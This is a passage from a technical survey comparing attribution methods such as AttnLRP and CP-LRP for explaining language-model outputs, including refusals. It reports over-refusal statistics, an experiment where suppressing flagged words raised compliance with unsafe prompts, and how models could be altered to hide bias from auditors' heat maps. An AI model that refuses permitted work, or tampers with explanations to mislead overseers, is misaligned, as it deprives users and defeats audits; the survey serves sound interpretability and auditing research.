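AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on both tasks by much more than the reported uncertainties of about 0.05 and 0.13. On Wikipedia, it beat gradient-weighted attention rollout, a simpler method, by a much smaller margin. AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect, did worse than random on film reviews even though it is itself based on perturbation.

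The same study also had models answer questions about passages that contained the answers. When a model answered correctly, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the answer in the passage. On Mixtral 8x7b, it did so 96 per cent of the time for AttnLRP and 50 per cent for CP-LRP. The special rule for expert routing accounted for 18 of the 46 percentage points between them. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither experts nor the same kind of gated layers, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent. The large difference on Mixtral therefore doesn't show that CP-LRP handles ordinary attention badly.

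A second measure was the overlap between the tokens with positive scores and the tokens in the answer, calculated as the number in both groups divided by the number in either. If the answer has four tokens and six tokens score positively, three of them in the answer, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. On Mixtral, AtMan had an overlap of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP. The top-scoring token from gradient-weighted attention rollout was in the answer 91 per cent of the time, but the method's overlap was only 0.40 because it also gave positive scores to much of the surrounding text.

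Achtibat and colleagues describe these as measures of plausibility and acknowledge that the model may not rely only on the answer. In their Everest question, for example, a faithful explanation should give some relevance to "1922", but doing so lowers its overlap score. The model may also have learned the answer in training, in which case the passage matters less than the test assumes.

### Tasks with known relevant tokens

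Other tests use tasks in which the researcher has good reason to know which words should matter. Arras and colleagues used their verb task, which contains about 29,000 natural sentences and in which the subject is the word that should matter. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
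|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 77.5 | 68.8 | – | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 82.3 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.5 | 74.7 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP clearly scored best on the Llama models but ranked third on GPT-2 XL. On BERT base it did only as well as using the size of the plain gradient, which was little better than random on Llama. ALTI-Logit, which scored best on GPT-2, treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. So the method that performs best on one family of models may perform poorly on another.

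Even on Llama-3.2-1B, only 39 per cent of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, compared with 13 per cent for random scores. Some of the remaining relevance may be correctly placed, since the subject isn't the only useful word. The answer key can also be wrong, as in an earlier benchmark that marked the first subject in each sentence even when the verb belonged to a different one. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token.

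A needle-in-a-haystack test makes the relevant text easier to identify. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked Llama 2 7B to repeat it. They then measured the hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question. All seven methods they tested, which did not include LRP, put more than half of the score on irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, the hit ratios of several methods came close to that of a method that scored every token equally.

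These results may look worse than they are in practice. Suppose the relevant text has a total score of 1 and each of 4,000 irrelevant tokens scores 0.001. The irrelevant tokens then add up to 4, so the hit ratio is only 20 per cent, although every important token could still rank above every irrelevant one. Such a method would work well for an analyst who looks at the ten highest scores, but it would mislead one who adds up the relevance of whole passages.

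Pramanik and colleagues combined a passage from a story with a scientific passage that answered a question. Their measure adds the scores of the important tokens in the scientific passage and subtracts those in the story. They report values of up to 5.10 for their own method, HETA, and 3.78 for the best of the nine other methods. LRP was not among them. But they state that the scores in each prompt sum to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so the measure should not exceed 1. The published values must be on another scale, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

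### Comparisons from 2026

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* compared AttnLRP, CP-LRP and the gradient on 60 real mistakes by small models on four benchmarks. The researchers used each method to score how much tokens contributed to a model ranking a wrong token above a correct one, then masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case, and the gradient succeeded in 96.7 per cent.

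In one case, a model was told to write a travel plan without commas but used one. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". The researchers consider the two LRP methods comparable in this setting, and the numbers support that. However, they count a case as fixed once the wrong token is no longer ranked first, even if another wrong token replaces it, and they don't report how many random tokens it would take to do the same.

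Jantsch and colleagues didn't include AttnLRP in their token tests, but their results for LTP also provide indirect evidence about it. LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. By default, it gives half of the weight in attention to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, and it splits the weight equally between the two branches of gated layers. The gradient form of AttnLRP uses the same proportions, so the two methods should give very similar scores.

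On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between recovery and disruption on factual sentences was 28.1 for LTP and 19.6 for the next best method. On questions about a passage, LTP scored 74.8, slightly ahead of the runner-up, the average attention from the last token, at 72.4. On film reviews, LTP led 30.2 to 11.9. Using attention weights thus seems to work quite well when the evidence is in one place, but poorly when it is spread over many words.

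Jantsch and colleagues also varied how they divided the weight between paths that carry content and paths that control attention and gating. Putting all the weight on content corresponds to the extended version of CP-LRP. On factual sentences, the token scores worked best when content received 50 to 70 per cent of the weight, which supports AttnLRP's equal split.

AttnLRP does less well at finding important components inside the model. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask to keep the components that matter most for a task, however many are kept. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, their method significantly outperformed AttnLRP and every other baseline they tuned. The comparison favours their method because it trains directly on the outcome being measured. Their method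 also needs many pairs of prompts, whereas LRP can explain a single prompt.

AttnLRP therefore still leads on short prompts for Llama-type models among the methods compared with it directly. It does not lead on GPT-2 or in finding internal components. On long prompts, its rank against DeltaTrace and FlashTrace depends on the task. Many recent comparisons omit LRP, so its rank against newer methods is often unknown.

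### Problems with removing tokens

Most of these tests remove tokens, which creates text that is rare or absent in the model's training data. Deleting "kill" from the example prompt leaves "How do I a Python process?" A change in the model's output may then reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing word.

The choice of replacement can also change which method scores best. Suppose replacing "kill" with "stop" lowers the refusal score by 4, but replacing it with a blank lowers it by only 1, because the model tends to refuse unclear requests. If replacing "process" lowers the score by 2 with either replacement, a method that ranks "kill" first agrees with only the first test. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Jantsch and colleagues reduce the first by replacing tokens only within the passage or review and leaving the instructions intact. Their replacement, a vector of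 zeros, is still unlike any real word.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, provide evidence that erasing part of a prompt can change a model's predictions more than erasing all of it. They measured how far predictions changed when words scored as important were erased, on a scale where 1 is the effect of erasing the whole input. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, one of their two models averaged above 1.5 for every scoring method, including random scores.

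Huang and Chan also found a flaw in a popular test meant to remove words more gently. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than removing words in order, and then checks how well the output is preserved. Methods with higher average scores tend to do better because they keep more words, whether or not those are the right ones. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words and came second out of eight methods, while integrated gradients kept only 18 words and did worse.

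When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, random scores fell to last place on average. But in the matching test that removes important words, random scores beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores at identifying which words to keep only when more than half of the words remained. Either the models needed a lot of context, or the methods ranked the most important words badly, and this test can't show which. Huang and Chan did not test LRP.

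After erasing words from a prompt, a faithfulness test can either recalculate the model's attention weights or keep the original ones. This choice affects comparisons between versions of LRP. With fixed weights, the test measures only the content that each word supplied, which is also what CP-LRP explains. Recalculating the weights adds each word's effect on attention, which AttnLRP tries to capture. A fair comparison of the two methods would therefore report results from both tests.

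Summary scores can hide the part of the ranking that analysts care about. Arora, Acharya and colleagues note that the main score on their benchmark gives most of its weight to large sets of components, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. The area between perturbation curves does not inflate a random ranking's score in this way, but in a long prompt it still gives little weight to the highest-ranked tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the top ten cover only 1 per cent of the horizontal axis, although they may be the only ones an analyst examines.

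### The lack of tests on refusals

None of these comparisons tested whether token scores correctly explain refusals. Arora, Acharya and colleagues studied refusal, but they looked for the weights responsible for it rather than the words. They found that returning 1 per cent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove refusals.

Results from other tasks may not carry over to refusals. In question answering, the model often copies a word from the passage, so the relevant token is easy to define and relatively easy to find. A refusal doesn't copy anything, and it may depend on a combination of the subject, the phrasing and the system prompt. Film review classification is probably the most similar of these tasks to refusal, because the evidence is spread over many words. AttnLRP did well on it, but the GPT-2 results show that a method's rank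 can also change with the model.

Nobody knows in advance which words made a model refuse, so researchers can't easily write an answer key for refusals. Perturbation curves don't need one, which makes them the easiest of these tests to apply, but their results are harder to interpret for refusals. Once enough words have been removed, the model may ask what the user meant instead of refusing. The refusal score then falls even if the removed words had nothing to do with the refusal, so a lower score is not evidence that the model would have complied.

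## Why relevance scores can mislead

A method can do well on faithfulness tests and still mislead in particular cases. AttnLRP's scores can change when a programmer rewrites a model without changing what it computes, and they often don't match the effect of removing a word. Some LRP rules produce almost the same heat map whichever output they explain, although the rules researchers use on current language models mostly avoid this. A developer can also alter a model so that its explanations change while its answers stay the same.

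### Different scores for the same function

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, showed that AttnLRP lacks this property. Their example multiplies three numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program can start with 2 × 3 or with 3 × 4, and AttnLRP divides the relevance of every product equally between its two factors:

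| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the top row, half of the 24 goes to the 4 and half to the intermediate result, which passes on 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If three words of a prompt supplied these numbers, the last word would look most important in one program and the first word in the other. LOO gives all three the same score, because setting any of them to zero lowers the output by 24. The Shapley value, which Achtibat and colleagues use to justify the equal split between two factors, also gives all three the same relevance, 8 each.

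LRP had related problems before AttnLRP. According to You and colleagues, researchers showed in 2017 that rearranging a network's ReLUs, functions that turn negative numbers into zero, could change its relevances without changing its output. Batch normalisation, a type of layer common in image networks, caused a similar problem. Developers solved it by merging each such layer with the one before it, but merging doesn't help with products.

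In a transformer, AttnLRP can give different relevance scores for two programs that compute the same function, so it isn't implementation invariant. A recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists LRP as implementation invariant under its standard rules. That is true of the ε-rule in a ReLU network without biases, where the rule gives the same result as gradient times input, because a function's gradient doesn't depend on how a program computes the function.

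You et al. also tested AttnLRP on a small attention network that recognised handwritten digits. They left out the softmax, which let them build two versions that multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. The two versions had the same weights and computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Leave-one-out (LOO) and integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores. AttnLRP's correlation with LOO was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with LOO, so a method can be implementation-invariant, meaning that it gives identical scores to networks that compute the same function, and still disagree with LOO.

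The correlations with LOO are harder to interpret than the 0.79. The researchers rescaled the scores for each image to sum to 1 before comparing them. If the original sum was negative, this reversed the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation. The rescaling could partly explain averages near or below zero.

In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. You et al. therefore say only that standard attention may have the same problem. The problem is clearer in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, which multiply three factors together: the gate, the second branch of the gated layer and the routing weight. AttnLRP's rule treats the routing weight as the last factor, so the routing weight receives half of the relevance and the other two factors receive a quarter each. If a program multiplied the routing weight into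 the gate first, the model's output would stay the same, but the second branch would receive half. In ordinary attention, adding the same amount to every raw attention score can also change AttnLRP's relevances, as shown earlier, although it leaves the head's output unchanged.

An analyst who always uses the same software on the same model can still compare scores across prompts. Comparing scores across models with different designs is riskier, because some of the difference may come from the order of operations.

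### Errors in the softmax step

You et al. also argue that propagating relevance through the softmax makes AttnLRP a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

One source of misleading relevance scores is the softmax, which spreads attention evenly when all the raw attention scores are equal. You et al. say that LRP then spreads relevance evenly too. This doesn't describe AttnLRP well, because its bias term absorbs this relevance when the raw scores are all zero. The tokens still receive relevance through their value vectors, as they do under CP-LRP.

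Relevance scores can mislead because AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a straight line, which can be far off when a raw score changes a lot. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values of 2 and 7, and both raw scores are 10. The attention weights are 0.5 each, and the output is 4.5. If the second raw score fell to 0, almost all the attention would move to the first token, and the output would fall by about 2.5. The straight line predicts a fall of 12.5 because it allows the second token's attention weight to go below zero. AttnLRP halves this number and gives the second raw score a relevance of 6.25 and the first −6.25, both larger in size than the output. If both raw scores were 0, the output would still be 4.5, but both relevances would be 0.

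The approximation can also miss large effects. If the raw scores are 10 and 0, the head attends almost entirely to the first token and its output is about 2. AttnLRP then sends almost no relevance through the softmax, even though removing the first token would move all the attention to the second and raise the output to 7. CP-LRP also misses this effect. It gives the first token a relevance of about 2, which suggests that removing the token would lower the output.

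To see how much this matters in practice, You et al. explained the predictions of two BERT models that classify film reviews, one trained on single sentences and the other on full-length reviews. They computed leave-one-out (LOO) scores by masking one token at a time. The table also shows the area between the perturbation curves; a larger area is better.

| Method | Correlation with LOO, short reviews | Correlation with LOO, long reviews | Area between curves, short reviews | Area between curves, long reviews |
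|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| LOO itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out (LOO) much better than AttnLRP did on short reviews, but barely better on long ones. On the perturbation curves, AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews and CP-LRP did better on long ones. LOO did worse than both on these curves, and much worse on long reviews, probably because long reviews contain more redundant words, which LOO tends to miss. LOO is therefore a doubtful standard for long prompts, and many of the prompts that safety researchers study are long.

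The gap on short reviews is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment can't show that the softmax rule caused it, because CP-LRP also drops the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values.

You et al. tried to locate the problem by using CP-LRP's rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On short reviews, using it in the last six layers raised the correlation with LOO from 0.22 to 0.55, while using it in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The results on long reviews only partly support this conclusion. Using CP-LRP's rule in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and using it in roughly the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30.

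The perturbation results on short reviews were also sensitive to small changes in the propagation rules. With CP-LRP's rule in every layer, the area between the curves was 0.79. Using AttnLRP's rule in only the first layer, and CP-LRP's in the rest, raised it to 0.98. The difference of 0.04 between the two standard methods is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and toy networks, and that masking tokens produces unusual inputs. BERT also reads text in both directions, unlike the models that write replies. On the verb task, Arras et al. found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on both BERT and Llama 3. The results from You et al. are good evidence that an AttnLRP score doesn't estimate the effect of deleting a token, but weak evidence for choosing CP-LRP to study refusals in a current chat model.

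### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps from image classifiers in two ways. They first replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. They then trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

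Plain gradients passed a test of whether heat maps depend on a network's trained weights, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed badly. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced heat maps that looked the same with trained weights and with completely random ones.

Heat maps from gradient times input still looked like the original picture after several rounds of randomisation, and rankings by absolute score stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The resemblance came mostly from the input, because multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves its outline visible. This is clearest with handwritten digits, where every background pixel is zero and therefore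 always scores zero.

These results matter for LRP because the ε-rule is closely related to gradient times input. Adebayo and colleagues tested the ε-rule directly only on handwritten digits. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested it on larger image networks, with every convolutional and linear layer randomised. On VGG-16, rankings by absolute ε-rule score still had a correlation of 0.34 with the original rankings, the highest of the methods compared. On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.25, close to that of integrated gradients. Those comparisons ignore signs, so they may miss most of the change. An analyst who colours tokens by absolute relevance would also miss changes in sign.

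### Which LRP rules ignore the output

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious failure in LRP rules that rely on positive contributions. The best known of these, the z⁺-rule, divides a neuron's relevance among only the inputs that contributed positively. Because the shares are all positive, each layer mixes the relevance a little more, and the choice of which output to explain gradually stops affecting the scores.

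Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other. An explanation of "Sorry" starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and an explanation of "Sure" starts with all of it on the right:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "Sorry" (left, right) | Relevance for "Sure" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
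| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches one of the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

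$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so $v$ can change only the size and sign of the result, and the pattern across the inputs is always $c$. Once the software divides a heat map by its largest value, the difference in size also disappears.

Negative shares keep the explanations from converging. If each neuron in the example passed on 150 per cent and −50 per cent instead, the two explanations would be (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) after one layer and would move further apart with every layer. Negative shares also let errors grow, which helps explain why methods that keep negative contributions tend to be noisier.

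In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, the z⁺-rule gave nearly the same heat map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph. The αβ-rule, which weights positive contributions more heavily than negative ones, had the same problem at its most common setting. When started from random relevances, both rules produced almost identical patterns, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. The patterns didn't converge under the basic rule that keeps all signs (the ε-rule with ε set to zero). Subtracting one heat map from another, as in a contrastive explanation, doesn't fix the failing rules, because they have already discarded most of the information about the output.

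The failure therefore doesn't extend to standard AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which use the ε-rule in the linear layers of language models. It does cast doubt on the positive-only variant that Voita, Sennrich and Titov applied to a translation model. Sixt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that model's attention and residual connections, but the failure also appeared in ResNet-50, which has residual connections. The γ-rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for image transformers, lies between the ε-rule and positive-only rules.

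### What randomisation tests can't show

Several of LRP's original developers dispute the use of randomisation tests to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a method producing random noise would pass easily, because its heat maps always change. They proved that uncorrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of image similarity. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on randomisation tests but clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

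They also argue that a faithful explanation should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers discard part of the input, the layers above can't use it, even if they are random. Residual connections preserve even more. In ResNet-34, an image network with such connections, the logits after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the original ones. Transformers have residual connections around every block, so randomising a few of their layers would raise the same problem.

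Binder and colleagues argue convincingly that high similarity after randomisation doesn't prove failure. However, their argument doesn't defend the z⁺-rule against Sixt and colleagues' test, which left the network unchanged and altered only the starting relevance to explain two different classes. The explanation of why a network saw a cat should differ from the explanation of why it might have seen a dog. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heat maps more charitably, as showing what input information the network used rather than how much each part mattered. Such maps could still be useful for images, but an analyst can't use them to determine which words favoured refusal over compliance.

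These studies all used image classifiers, so they don't establish how AttnLRP would perform on a randomised language model. An easy test on any model is to generate a heat map for a different output and compare the two. If "Sorry" and an unrelated word get the same heat map for the same prompt, the heat map doesn't explain why the model refused.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in its input. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a chosen baseline, such as an input of all zeros. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature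 gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a model with a single feature outputs 5 for the actual input and 2 for the baseline. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 3, the difference between the two outputs. The score is 3 whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the actual input, so the user can't tell from it whether increasing the feature would raise the output.

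Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features by treating the user's question as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. They show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

When a test decides which of two behaviours a model has, specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting the first when the second is true. Each is measured on the model for which the test does worst. A test based on attribution scores can't guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

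The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, with a baseline that reaches outside that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes models that behave identically near the input but differently elsewhere. Linear models don't meet the second assumption, and most attribution methods work well on them.

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, which usually matter far less than single words do in a prompt.

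The theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP. Its definitions assume that the scores depend only on the function the model computes, the baseline and the input, but AttnLRP's scores also depend on how a program carries out the computation. AttnLRP also isn't complete, because the bias term of its softmax rule absorbs relevance. In models without biases, CP-LRP comes closer to completeness because its scores add up to the output. In a ReLU network without biases, the ε-rule is both complete and linear if the baseline is zero. But doubling the input of such a network always doubles its output, so these networks aren't varied enough to meet the theorem's second assumption.

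Although LRP falls outside the theorem, it can still mislead about how changing the input affects the output. In the earlier GELU example, an input of −1 received a relevance of about −0.159, the amount the neuron added to the score. Dividing this by the input gives a positive coefficient, which suggests that raising the input would raise the output. But raising the input to −0.9 lowers the output to about −0.166. The relevance correctly describes what the neuron added, but the coefficient has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small change.

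Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model as many times as needed to find out. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, it takes roughly 20,000 to be over 90 per cent sure of detecting an effect of any of ten pixels on the output. Questions about prompts often need fewer. For example, one extra run shows whether replacing "kill" with "stop" lowers the refusal score.

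Attribution methods often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also take the theorem to mean that the methods must disagree, which it does not prove.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features, so the result limits rankings meant to hold for all such models. It doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of a particular model. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) studies the same issue by applying LRP to 200 copies of a text classifier that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. If two copies with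 the same accuracy get different heat maps, LRP may be unstable, or the copies may really use different words.

### Models altered to change their explanations

Attribution scores depend on a model's internal workings or on its responses to unusual inputs, while users see only its ordinary answers. Someone can therefore change the scores without noticeably changing the answers. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

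Sixt and colleagues mention two cases in which researchers altered the model itself. In one, slight changes to a network's architecture let researchers change at will the heat maps produced by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image. In the other, researchers built a biased classifier whose bias was hidden from SHAP and from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered inputs.

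LRP scores can in principle be manipulated, since two programs that compute the same function can receive different relevances. Implementation invariance, which requires such programs to receive the same scores, would prevent this kind of manipulation but not every kind. SHAP's scores don't depend on how a program is written, yet a biased classifier still produced misleading SHAP scores. Published demonstrations mostly involve images or tabular data, so it is unclear how hard it would be to manipulate LRP scores for a large language model without affecting its replies.

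A developer being audited may benefit from a harmless explanation, whereas researchers usually have no reason to distort the scores they compute. Suppose a model refuses more requests when they mention a particular nationality. If the developer has tampered with the scores, an auditor's heat maps might show most of the relevance on the subject of the request instead of the nationality, and the model's replies would not reveal the tampering. Scores could also mislead without any intent to deceive. If a developer trains or selects models partly for explanations that look good, the explanations may look better while the behaviour stays the same.

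An auditor can reduce the risk by computing the scores independently, with rules chosen in advance, and by checking that the weights match those of the model the public uses. This protects against altered software, but it doesn't help if the public model's own weights have been altered. Changing the prompt is a stronger check. If the manipulation leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged, swapping one nationality for another in otherwise identical requests will still reveal any difference in refusals, regardless of the heat maps. The new prompts should resemble what real users might write, because a model could behave differently when words are blank or missing.

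## Finding the prompt tokens behind refusals and compliance

Swapping words in a prompt and comparing the replies can also show which words matter in an ordinary refusal. Not all studies of refusal and compliance do this, and few use LRP. Some score tokens with other attribution methods, and others change the prompt without scoring its tokens.

A word can score high because it caused the refusal. It may also score high because it carries the topic, so that replacing it turns the prompt into a different request, or because it tends to occur in prompts that the model refuses for other reasons.

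### Topic words and causes of refusal

Suppose an analyst asks a model four questions and, for each one, records the logit of a refusal minus the logit of a compliant reply. The model refuses when the difference is positive.

| | a process | my neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop … | −5 | −4 |
| How do I kill … | −3 | 6 |

Replacing "stop" with "kill" raises the score by 2 in the question about the process, but by 10 in the question about the neighbour. The difference of 8 comes from the combination of words:

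$$f(\text{kill, neighbour}) - f(\text{stop, neighbour}) - f(\text{kill, process}) + f(\text{stop, process}) = 8$$

The score rises by 11 between the question about stopping a process and the one about killing a neighbour. "Kill" alone adds 2, "my neighbour" alone adds 1, and the combination adds another 8. An attribution method gives each word a single number, so it has to divide the 8 between them. The Shapley value would give each word half, for totals of 6 and 5. These scores are reasonable, but an analyst who concludes from them that "kill" triggers refusals would wrongly expect the model to refuse a question about killing a process.

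Real models also depend on more than single words. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) compiled 340 safe prompts that look dangerous and 240 unsafe ones for comparison. Some pairs differ by only a few words, such as a safe prompt about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights and an unsafe one about strangling a person. None of the four models they tested refused any of the 25 questions about definitions and basic facts, including one about the chemical composition of sarin. On harmless tasks such as translating "How to make a bomb" into Spanish, no model refused more than 6 per cent of the prompts, even counting partial refusals.

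Dangerous words in these prompts were therefore not enough to cause a refusal. Refusals also varied by model. Qwen2-VL refused 48 per cent of questions about historical events such as the Srebrenica massacre, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused none of them. A list of trigger words that explains one model's refusals may therefore not explain another's.

### Trigger words in over-refusal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to find the trigger words automatically. They applied SHAP, integrated gradients and feature ablation (masking one token at a time) to Llama-3.1-8B, but did not use LRP.

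Each prompt in their benchmark comes with labels for the words that look likely to cause a refusal. SHAP matched these labels with 82 per cent accuracy, integrated gradients with 76 per cent and feature ablation with 71 per cent. These figures therefore measure plausibility. A simple list of violent words might also have matched the labels well, but the researchers report no such baseline. The model complied with about eleven in twelve safe prompts, so there were few false refusals to explain.

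Yuan and colleagues describe feature ablation as measuring the change in the model's output probability, but they don't specify which output, so exactly what the scores explain is unclear. The choice of output matters, as it does for LRP. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. About 88 per cent of refusals began with this phrase, yet its log-probability ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 76 per cent of the time.

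Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of reducing false refusals, all based on the words that SHAP identified. They told the model to ignore the flagged words, had a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them, or reduced the model's attention to them while slightly suppressing some logits. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with.

| Model | Prompts | No change | Ignore words | Rephrase | Steer attention |
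|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Safe | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Safe | 86.8 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe | 88.4 | 91.5 | 96.8 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | 91.6 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unsafe | 39.0 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Unsafe | 28.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe | 65.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

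Every method raised compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts. On Llama-2-13B, attention steering raised compliance by 15.5 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 9.6 for safe ones. Because fewer safe prompts had been refused to begin with, the smaller increase represented a larger share of refusals: steering removed about 73 per cent of the refusals of safe prompts and 22 per cent of the refusals of unsafe ones. The flagged words therefore seem to have contributed to both kinds of refusal, as one would expect if they often named the dangerous subject.

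This experiment is weak evidence that SHAP found the right words. Rephrasing worked best on safe prompts, but it can change the whole sentence. Telling the model to ignore a word leaves that word in the prompt and repeats it. Most importantly, Yuan and colleagues didn't apply the same treatments to randomly chosen words. Telling a model to ignore "Christmas" might work as well as telling it to ignore "strangle", in which case the token scores didn't help.

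The published rates also can't come from a single response to each of the benchmark's 240 unsafe prompts, because no whole number out of 240 gives 68.5 per cent. The researchers may have used a different set of prompts for this part of the study.

### Replacing one word at a time

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) made the missing comparison in *Which Words a Model Fears*, a later study of eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had scored as unimportant changed refusal by at most 2 points.

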